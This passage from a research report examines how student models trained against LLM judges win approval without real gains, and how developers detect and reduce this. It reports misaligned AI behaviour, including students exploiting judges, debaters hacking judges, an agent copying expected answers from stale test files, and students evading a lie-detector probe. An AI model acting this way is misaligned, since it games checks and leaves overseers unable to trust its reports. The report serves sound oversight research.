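The student gets slightly fewer questions right than before, but the reviewer now accepts most of its mistakes, so it looks much improved if judged on approval alone.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Kenton and colleagues used to track their judge, is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each answer: whether it is right and whether the reviewer accepts it. The formula given earlier can be rearranged as

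MCC = (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) × √(p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a)))

where p is the share of answers that are right and a the share that the reviewer accepts. The first factor measures how well the reviewer separates right from wrong. After training it is only 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18, and the square root is 1.66, which gives 0.30. If the reviewer had kept its original error rates, it would have accepted 63 of the new answers, and the MCC would still be 0.62. The whole fall therefore comes from a change in how the reviewer responds to the student's answers. The coefficient also falls when a reviewer starts rejecting good answers, which is one reason Kenton and colleagues chose it for runs with a hostile critic.

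### A hidden answer key

The most direct test is to mark a sample of answers against a key that is not used in training. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers the reviewer accepts, can reveal a problem before accuracy does. For example, a student might go from 60 right answers out of 100 to 55, while the reviewer goes from accepting 12 of the 40 wrong answers to accepting 36 of the 45. The drop in accuracy could easily be chance, but the rise in the false-positive rate almost certainly isn't.

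The sample has to come from the trained student. A developer might hope to measure the reviewer's error rates once, before training, and use them to correct later scores. If a reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then

estimated accuracy = (approval − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30)

This correctly gives 60% before training. Afterwards it gives (0.90 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 100%, when the true figure is 55%.

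In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to prefer answers it had judged acceptable, and used a hidden answer key to measure its accuracy. The model answered grade-school maths problems in a format that left it little room to reason. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the gap between approval and accuracy did not widen, so the judge's rewards had caused the widening.

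That gap depends on how often the student is wrong:

approval − accuracy = (share wrong × false-positive rate) − (share right × false-negative rate)

In the invented example, the gap is 0.45 × 0.80 − 0.55 × 0.02 ≈ 0.35. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so checking against a hidden answer key can reveal the largest gap on questions the student usually gets wrong. When Zhou let the same model reason, it got 84% of problems right before training, and the gap after training was only nine points.

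Zhou's main setting was artificial in that the judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, which made it much better at them than the student. Chance also affected the results. With a Gemma model as student and judge, the inflation appeared in three of five runs, so a single run without it is weak evidence that a training method avoids it.

An answer key can also mislead, either by rewarding lucky guesses or by being wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an account of automated prompt improvement for legal and software work, describes a data-import bug that labelled some non-compliant contracts as compliant. The system then "improved" its prompt by deleting correct rules about tax clauses. A key also stops being hidden once developers use it to choose between versions, as happened when Anthropic's Claude agents had unlimited submissions.

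### A second judge

Without an answer key, developers often use a stronger judge from another model family to check the reviewer's scores. Suppose that each judge's average score is the true quality of the answers plus a bias, and that the second judge's bias stays the same throughout training. If the second judge's scores fall, quality must then have fallen. If the reviewer's scores rise over the same period, the student must have exploited the reviewer.

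The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the bias being fixed. In this table, each row is a different possible history of a training run, with changes in points:

| History | Quality | First judge's bias | Second judge's bias | First judge's score | Second judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge's bias is fixed | −5 | +20 | 0 | +15 | −5 |
| Second judge dislikes the new style | +5 | +10 | −10 | +15 | −5 |
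| Both judges like the new style | −5 | +20 | +12 | +15 | +7 |
| Second judge's bias is fixed | +7 | +8 | 0 | +15 | +7 |

The first two histories produce the same scores, although quality fell in one and rose in the other. The last two also produce the same scores as each other. Developers observe only two changes, which are not enough to determine three unknowns, and a third judge would add another unknown.

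The biases of real judges vary with style. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested judges on altered answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and found that their bias was strongly asymmetric and varied with the type of cue and the subject. Some judges also penalize a change that others reward, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when conference papers used bolder rhetoric.

Shared bias is probably the more serious problem, because it makes a failure look like a success. Zhou had other judges mark the Qwen model's answers from before and after an early round of training. None of them had influenced that training, but all of them accepted more of its wrong answers afterwards:

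| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Most of the damage came from each judge being lenient by itself, rather than from mistakes the three families shared. The three judges all accepted the same 581 wrong answers, and about 497 would have been accepted by all three even if their errors after training had been independent. When Zhou trained the student against all three judges at once, the student learned to satisfy them together, and the 14-billion-parameter judge, which had no part in the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

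Keeping a measure out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays reliable. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments with a language-model monitor and a separate probe that reads a model's internal activity to detect deception. Training against either one sometimes degraded the other.

How the second judge works may matter more than which company made it. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers even when told to work out the solution independently. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the student's answer still in view. A judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. That error rate was about 7% here, so the student's answer must have been swaying the judge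 when it accepted 72%.

Having the judge solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the student's is a good test when the judge can do the task and answers are easy to compare. On programming problems, writing its own solution first helped a judge with eight billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. Once a student is better than every available judge, this test will reject correct answers that the judge can't reach.

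Average scores can also hide what happens on individual prompts. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) compared successive versions of small students, about the size of GPT-2, using a learned reward and two outside judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In three of 12 settings, the reward rose while the main judge's score fell on individual prompts, but never in the averages. Abahana treats it as a separate warning sign when the two outside judges' scores move in opposite directions, without assuming that either judge is right.

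The rates in that study call for caution, however. In the most aggressive setting, the reward rose and the judge's score fell in 37 of 256 comparisons, while both rose in 26, both fell in 27, and the reward fell and the judge's score rose in 30. Two unrelated or very noisy scores would produce roughly this even a split. A single rating from 1 to 10 can easily change by a point by chance, so developers need repeated ratings before they draw strong conclusions from one prompt.

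A judge that tracks quality across prompts may still choose badly between answers to the same prompt. In one test from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but using it to pick the best answer achieved only 21% of the possible gain. In a smaller test, the correlation was 0.70 and the gain 2.2%. A judge can have a high correlation because it recognises which prompts are easy, which doesn't help it compare an old and a new answer to the same prompt.

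### Adjusting for style

Another approach is to estimate how much of a student's gain comes from its style and subtract it. Chatbot Arena, the public ranking based on users' votes, does this for features such as length and formatting. The usual model is

log-odds that the new answer wins = quality advantage + γ × style difference

where γ is the value that reviewers place on the style. Suppose that a trained student's answers beat its old ones 65% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.62. If the new answers are one unit longer on average and γ is 0.5, the remaining advantage is 0.12, or a win rate of about 53%. Most of the apparent improvement was length.

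Estimating γ requires data in which style varies at least partly independently of whether an answer comes from the old or new model. A public ranking provides this variation because it has many models, each of which writes both long and short answers. But a developer comparing two versions of one student may find that every new answer is long and every old one is short, in which case no statistical method can separate the effect of length from that of quality.

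The adjustment can understate or overstate the improvement. If the new proofs are longer because they include a step that the old ones left out, adjusting for length hides a real improvement. The adjustment also corrects only for features that somebody thought to measure. In Zhou's experiment, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly laid out but had arithmetic errors, and they were shorter after training than before. An adjustment that assumed judges prefer longer answers would have made that student look even better.

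### Changing the style or the content

Rewriting gets around some of these difficulties because it creates the missing comparisons. Developers can put the old answers into the new style and the new answers into the old style, and then have the reviewer mark all four sets. If the changed error rates in the opening example were entirely due to style, the reviewer would accept

| | Old style | New style |
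|---|---|---|
| Old content (60 right) | 66% | 91% |
| New content (55 right) | 63% | 90% |

Changing the style adds 25 to 27 points, while changing the content subtracts one to three. If the student had really improved, most of the gain would have remained after its new answers were rewritten in the old style.

Wahi describes a case that this test would catch. The judge in a compliance task favoured certain technical terms, so the optimiser added a standard preamble full of them to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects did not improve.

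The opposite test changes the content but not the style. A tester takes a correct solution, replaces one step with a wrong one, and carries the error through to the final answer, keeping the length, tone and layout the same. The reviewer should reject the result, and the share of these altered solutions it accepts is its false-positive rate. Measuring this rate doesn't require an answer key for the whole task, because the tester knows where each mistake is.

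Both versions depend on a rewrite that changes only the style. A language model asked to change the tone of an argument may also repair a weak step or introduce a new error. Rewriting both answers in each pair, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, evens out the effect of the rewriter's own style. Checking that the meaning survived is harder, and for difficult answers it may need the same expertise as judging them. Some features also belong to both style and substance. For example, removing an unjustified "clearly" changes both an argument's tone and what it claims.

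Tests that alter answers to see how a reviewer reacts are sometimes called evaluator stress tests. Roy and colleagues used a more aggressive kind to test rubrics, with an attacker instead of a fixed list of edits. An attack counts as successful only if the judge gives the answer a high score and a second model, which is not shown the score or the attacker's strategy, confirms that the answer violates the criterion's purpose.

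Agreement between judges was a poor guide to how hard a rubric was to exploit. Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing rubrics, and the method that led to the most agreement did not produce the rubrics that were hardest to exploit. That makes sense, since judges can agree on the same mistaken reading of a rule. The confirming model may also share the judge's blind spots, and the test would then miss the attacks that matter most. A student in training may find a weakness that the attacker missed, or never find one that the attacker found.

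### Trying the student on new data

Real skill should carry over to new data, so a gain that disappears there looks suspicious. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. A small model learned from human preferences in one dataset, then labelled more of that dataset for a student with about eight billion parameters. The researchers then tested both models on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

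The student's lead is its accuracy minus its supervisor's, measured first on the original dataset and then on a new one. A student trained by plain imitation on a dataset called UltraFeedback led by 1.74 percentage points on that dataset, 5.79 on a new helpfulness dataset and 0.60 on another. A developer who had tested the student on only one of the new datasets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

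Le and colleagues also penalise a student for getting worse at home:

net transfer = lead on new data − any shortfall on the original data

One method produced a student that beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on new data but trailed it by 15.67 points on the original dataset, for a net score of −5.72. Performance gap recovered was a particularly poor predictor of how well a student would do on new data. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on its original dataset, which is possible when the gap is tiny, but did slightly worse than its supervisor on a new one.

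Poor transfer doesn't prove that a student has learned to please its supervisor, because it may have learned something real but narrow. On new datasets, students trained by plain imitation were on average 6.37 points below the ceiling set by strong models trained on correct labels. Only 1.15 of those points were due to the weak labels. The rest remained even with correct labels, because the datasets differ in their prompts, annotators and ideas of a good answer. The same caution applies to reinforcement learning, where *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, found that methods with strong benchmark scores struggled when the type of data or the difficulty changed.

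High scores on new problems are weak evidence of real improvement if the same reviewer marks the answers. For example, the DeepMind student's impersonation of its judge worked almost as well on new problems as on old ones. A test on new problems therefore needs a measure of quality independent of the original reviewer.

### Cases that nobody should pass

Wahi's team accidentally found another useful check when an early version of its contract-review agent passed all 47 cases in a test suite, including one with a mistaken reference answer. That answer required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation, which no sensible reading of the contract supports.

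The agent had found files from earlier test runs in its workspace and copied the expected answers from them. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." When the researchers removed the files and the agent's tools, it passed 32 of 47 cases (68.1%). Across six test suites, runs with access to the files all scored 100%, while runs without the files scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. These are single runs, but repeating an unchanged suite usually changed the result by no more than one case, so chance can't explain a 15-case difference.

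The agent handed in the expected answer without doing the work. This was reward hacking, but not approval-seeking in the sense used here, because the agent did not persuade a judge to accept a bad answer. The clean sandbox made a difference because it removed the shortcut. Using a stricter judge or rewriting the answers in a plainer style would not have helped.

Wahi now plants impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. This method doesn't require knowing how the cheating works, but a model that cheats carefully could deliberately fail the planted cases.

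Developers might test for approval-seeking by giving the student impossible tasks, such as summarising an attachment that does not exist or proving a statement they know to be false. Any summary or proof that the reviewer accepts is then a false positive. If the acceptance rate for these answers rises from 10% to 60% during training, the student has become better at passing off wrong answers. A reply that the task is impossible should count separately, as a success. But impossible tasks may not resemble ordinary hard ones, so a student could learn to recognise missing attachments and still mislead its reviewer about subtle errors in real documents.

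### A procedure with ground truth

When a task has checkable answers, a developer can test the judge before training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each problem, then judge them and choose the one it rated highest. The gap between its approval and the true pass rate grew from 20 points with one program to 59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked barely changed. Such a result suggests that training against this judge will probably go wrong, and the test takes far less compute than a training run.

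The developer should then set aside a hidden set of problems, including some from a different source and a few impossible ones, and run the student where it can't reach the answers. At regular intervals, people or a program mark fresh answers against the key. They record accuracy and the two error rates separately, because the MCC alone can fall slightly when a student really improves. It also helps to calculate the false-positive rate only on problems that the student fails both before and after training, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues did.

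If accuracy rises and the false-positive rate stays level, the improvement is real on these problems. If accuracy stays flat and the false-positive rate rises, the student is winning approval without improving. If both rise, the developer can use the reviewer's original error rates to estimate how much of the gain in approval comes from each, as in the earlier mixed case. Rewriting then helps to find the cause, and a log-reading detector like the one built for CHERRL can suggest which cues to try, but neither is needed to establish that there is a problem. These tests don't show whether the student is acting from habit or aiming at its grader's approval, which the experiments with contrastive beliefs were meant to test.

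### A procedure without ground truth

Research proposals, legal advice and long reports have no complete answer key, but developers can still establish some things with certainty. They can plant errors in good answers, set impossible tasks, and check the verifiable parts of an answer, such as quotations, calculations and code. They need a fresh set of tests for each new version of the student, with errors planted in that version's own answers and written in its current style.

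Developers can compare old and new answers to the same prompts, with the order hidden and both versions rewritten in a common style. The judge should come from another model family and, if it can, write its own answer first. Experts should also examine a random sample for much longer than the original reviewer had, because checking only the cases where judges disagree would miss the mistakes they share. If the new answers are still judged better after these checks, and the reviewer still catches deliberately planted errors, the case for real improvement is fairly strong. If the advantage disappears in the common style, developers should assume it came from presentation, which counts as an improvement only if they wanted that presentation.

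No combination of these tests can show whether the student makes mistakes that every available reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer accepts 90 answers out of 100. Perhaps 55 of the 100 are right and it has accepted 36 wrong ones, as in the opening example, or perhaps 88 are right and it has accepted four wrong ones. If the other judges and the experts accept the same 90 answers, their verdicts are identical in both cases. Planted errors don't help, because a tester can plant only errors that somebody already knows how to recognise, and training may have favoured errors that nobody does. More judges help only if one of them can see the mistake. Otherwise developers have to wait for a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as an experiment that fails to replicate, and some answers will never be tested this way.

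## Which changes to reviewing keep approval tied to quality?

When a judge applies the same rubric at every training step, the student model can learn an easy way to satisfy a criterion and earn the same credit for it on every prompt. For example, it might open every answer with a bulleted summary to look well organised. Developers can change the rubric so that such tricks earn credit less reliably. They can also ask the reviewer for something other than a verdict, or help it reach a better verdict.

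### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, change which criteria count at each step:

1. The student writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The judge marks every answer against the whole rubric, which has nearly 30 criteria on average.
3. The training program drops a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates each answer's reward from the rest.
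4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the student. The next step uses a new selection.

The same selection of criteria applies to all 16 answers, because otherwise an answer could score higher by getting easier ones. The judge marks the full rubric anyway, so the method needs no extra judging.

Dropout makes narrow advantages less dependable. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 6 points on a single criterion, while another beats it by 1 point on each of six criteria. If the program drops each criterion with probability 0.5, both answers lead by 3 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of √(6 × 0.25) ≈ 1.2. Training should therefore pick up the narrow advantage more slowly. However, a trick that exploits one criterion still gets the same average reward relative to honest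 work, so by this argument dropout should delay the trick but not prevent it. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer the argument only as an intuition.

The students were Qwen3 models trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded their answers to separate test questions. The table shows the average scores Claude gave late in training.

| Student's parameters | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
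|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Most of the gain came from a slower decline. On science, the largest student's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. Even with dropout, the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected 29.5% of all the criteria, compared with 37.3% without it.

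The medical gains could be due to chance. Almost every figure comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated the four-billion-parameter medical run that dropped half the criteria, the score was 23.1 instead of the original 26.2, no better than with the full rubric. The largest medical student did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

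Repetition in a rubric also makes dropout less effective. If three criteria state the same requirement in different words, dropping each independently with probability 0.5 removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together as a block removes all three half the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the main comparisons, but in the one setting with repeated runs, ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair.

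### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout leaves bad criteria as they are. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to repair them first. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France gives full marks to any answer that names Paris, including one that places Paris in Asia. To find such gaps, their system, RubricArmor, uses an attacking model to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. A quality judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, and a repair model then rewrites the criteria. The system keeps the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and a further check approves the new wording. The cycle runs up to seven times for each question.

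Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. A judge using the repaired rubrics chose the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out bad answers. Students trained on the repaired rubrics came first on 13 of 15 measures, though always by less than two points.

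The repairs take several rounds of model calls per question, but developers make them only once. A more serious problem is that the same language model is used as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so a flaw it can't recognise will survive every round. There is also little direct evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers did not track whether reward and quality diverged during training, and GPT-4.1 marked the final answers while its smaller relative GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards. The students kept their lead after adjustments for length and style, which is mildly encouraging.

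### A critic whose claims are checked

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid long rubrics by checking only the requirement an answer is most likely to fail, since an answer that meets that one meets them all. A critic model names one suspected fault, such as a false date in a biography or an input that breaks a program, and an outside check decides whether the fault is real. The critic earns the reward if it is, and otherwise the student does. Both models learn throughout training.

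The critic in Google DeepMind's debate experiment was rewarded for persuading a judge, and it learned to bluster. Bluster doesn't help an RLAC critic, because the check doesn't depend on how the critic argues.

RLAC raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9% for a student with eight billion parameters. The researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia. Checking every fact instead gave 86.7% and took 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. On programming benchmarks, RLAC improved two students by 2.4 and 1.5 points on average, slightly more than ordinary training on software tests did.

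The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it in the programming task, the share of its test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. In a biography run with a smaller student, eventually only about 19% of the facts the frozen critic flagged as errors were wrong. Picking facts at random would have done almost as well, since 17.5% of the facts in that student's test biographies were wrong. For a critic that kept learning, the figure was about 40%. The student with the frozen critic also wrote fewer correct facts (17.8 per biography against 21.6), but a slightly higher share of its facts were correct, so the frozen critic would have looked better on that measure alone.

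RLAC depends on the outside check. When the researchers replaced the check's verdicts with random ones, the student ended up slightly less accurate than before training. The student can also exploit anything the check doesn't cover. For example, a check for false statements doesn't penalise a biography that leaves out the difficult parts of the subject's life.

### Asking the weak model for advice

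A weak model may be able to give useful advice on an answer it can't reliably mark. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write an answer, a weak model comment on it, and the strong model revise it. Without any training, comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on instruction following from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%, or about three questions. Noticing a missed instruction probably takes less expertise than finding an error in advanced physics.

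Some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. With 16 tries at each instruction-following problem, Phi-4 succeeded at least once on 77.8% of problems by itself and on 90.8% when it revised each try using a comment on that try. When it used one randomly chosen comment for all 16 revisions, it still succeeded on 88.5%. The study did not include revision without a comment.

On-policy critique distillation trains the student to do without the advice. The student answers a question, receives a comment and revises. The method keeps the comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant. For each comment it keeps, the student then goes back over its original answer, and at every word training reduces

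KL(probabilities without the comment ‖ probabilities with the comment)

This makes the student behave more as though it had already received the advice. Accuracy on instruction following rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but had fallen to 39.3% by the end of training.

The filter needs ground truth to check whether a revised answer is correct. This check protects the student from misleading advice and removes any reward for pleasing the weak model, but the weak model is then not the only source of supervision. Jin and colleagues don't compare their method with training directly on the same correctness check, so how much the comments add is unclear. A developer without an answer key would have to find another way to discard bad advice.

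### Helping the judge with a debate

Another option is to keep the weak judge but give it better arguments. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters made the judge four percentage points more accurate, while training a single model to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

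Prover-verifier games, which Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested in 2024, were meant to make solutions easier to check. A small verifier learned from correct labels to tell right maths solutions from wrong ones. A stronger prover was rewarded for right solutions that the verifier accepted or, in a "sneaky" role, for wrong ones that it accepted. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that legible reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion.

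The results of two 2026 studies of debate seem to conflict. Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train debaters against a weaker judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that accuracy in maths rose with this training, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

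In an experiment by Elasky and colleagues that involved no training, a strong model solved programming or logic problems, and a second copy of the model said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker judge then gave a verdict. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution unopposed. The score below, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

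| Strong model and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's claims. The false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument made no difference.

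The two studies differ mainly in what they measured, so their results are compatible. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic can tell a judge something useful. Their critic was free to agree with a correct solution and earned nothing for winning. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, both debaters were also learning what persuades the judge, so a critic that started out helpful could become less so. Good verdicts from untrained critics are probably necessary for debate training to work, but they don't show that the verdicts will stay good once the critics are trained.

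Debate may help the weakest judges least. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues report that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability. Five pairings are too few to show whether the judge's ability, the critic's advantage or the habit of checking matters most.

People may make better use of a debate than AI judges do. Carro and colleagues asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about science or technology, with about half of them starting from a mistaken belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Talking to a single AI advocate made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to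 chance.

### Using a lie detector

Reviewers can also use information from inside the student. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise deceptive answers from a model's internal activity. Each answer in their data either discloses or hides an awkward fact available to the assistant, such as a leak of the user's personal details. An expensive, reliable reviewer scores the answers that the classifier flags, and a cheap reviewer scores the rest. These scores train a reward model, which then trains the student. The classifier plays no direct part in reinforcement learning, so the student gets no direct reward for evading it.

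The researchers simulated both reviewers. The truth beat a flagged lie 88% of the time but beat an unflagged lie only 27% of the time. If the detector catches 60% of lies, the truth therefore wins

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.27 ≈ 0.64

or 64% of comparisons. That may not be enough, because the reward model can learn what the unflagged lies have in common and reward those. The less sensitive the detector was, the more the reward model favoured undetected lies, and students trained on such reward models told more of them. When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected deception in the trained students ranged from 34% of answers for a Llama model with one billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. A cheaper version, which simply rejected every flagged answer, worked about as well.

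A lie detector needs to be trained on labelled examples of deception that resemble the answers it will later review. Detectors that read the internal activity of Qwen models wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when they were trained on a different dataset and set to catch 90% of lies. A lie detector is also unlikely to help with sincere mistakes, since a student that believes its wrong answer isn't lying.

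Training also produced a new surface cue. The smallest Qwen student began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately" and a phrase such as "I must inform you." Many of these answers were truthful, but Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the wording earned high rewards whatever followed it. Honest answers in this dataset often give bad news, so a reward model could easily learn to reward the tone of bad news instead of honesty.

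### Does the student just move to the next weakness?

Closing one loophole often leads the student to another, at least for a while. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first loophole their student had found, it began exploiting another within 20 steps. But a loophole spreads only if it earns more reward than the student's average answer, so the less rewarding ones stop spreading once the student has improved enough. Closing loopholes therefore helps most when the student can improve substantially before it finds the next one. On problems it can't learn to solve, every remaining loophole still earns more than its average answer.

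Rubric Dropout, RubricArmor and debate need no answer key or other trusted check during training. Neither does the confidence loss, which relies on what the student already knows. But quality still declined under Rubric Dropout, and the debaters trained by Wells and colleagues still learned to hack their judge. Developers also need an independent measure of quality to choose settings, such as the share of criteria to drop, or to stop training before quality falls.

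A trusted check can help even if it is imperfect or incomplete. RLAC made student models better at programming even though its tests were incomplete, and on the longer biographies it needed less than a fifth as many checks as verifying every fact. A developer who has only a few hours of expert review might do best to let a critic choose which claims the experts examine. Wu and colleagues tried this only with automated checks, so we don't yet know whether it works when the checker is a person whom the student can also learn to persuade.
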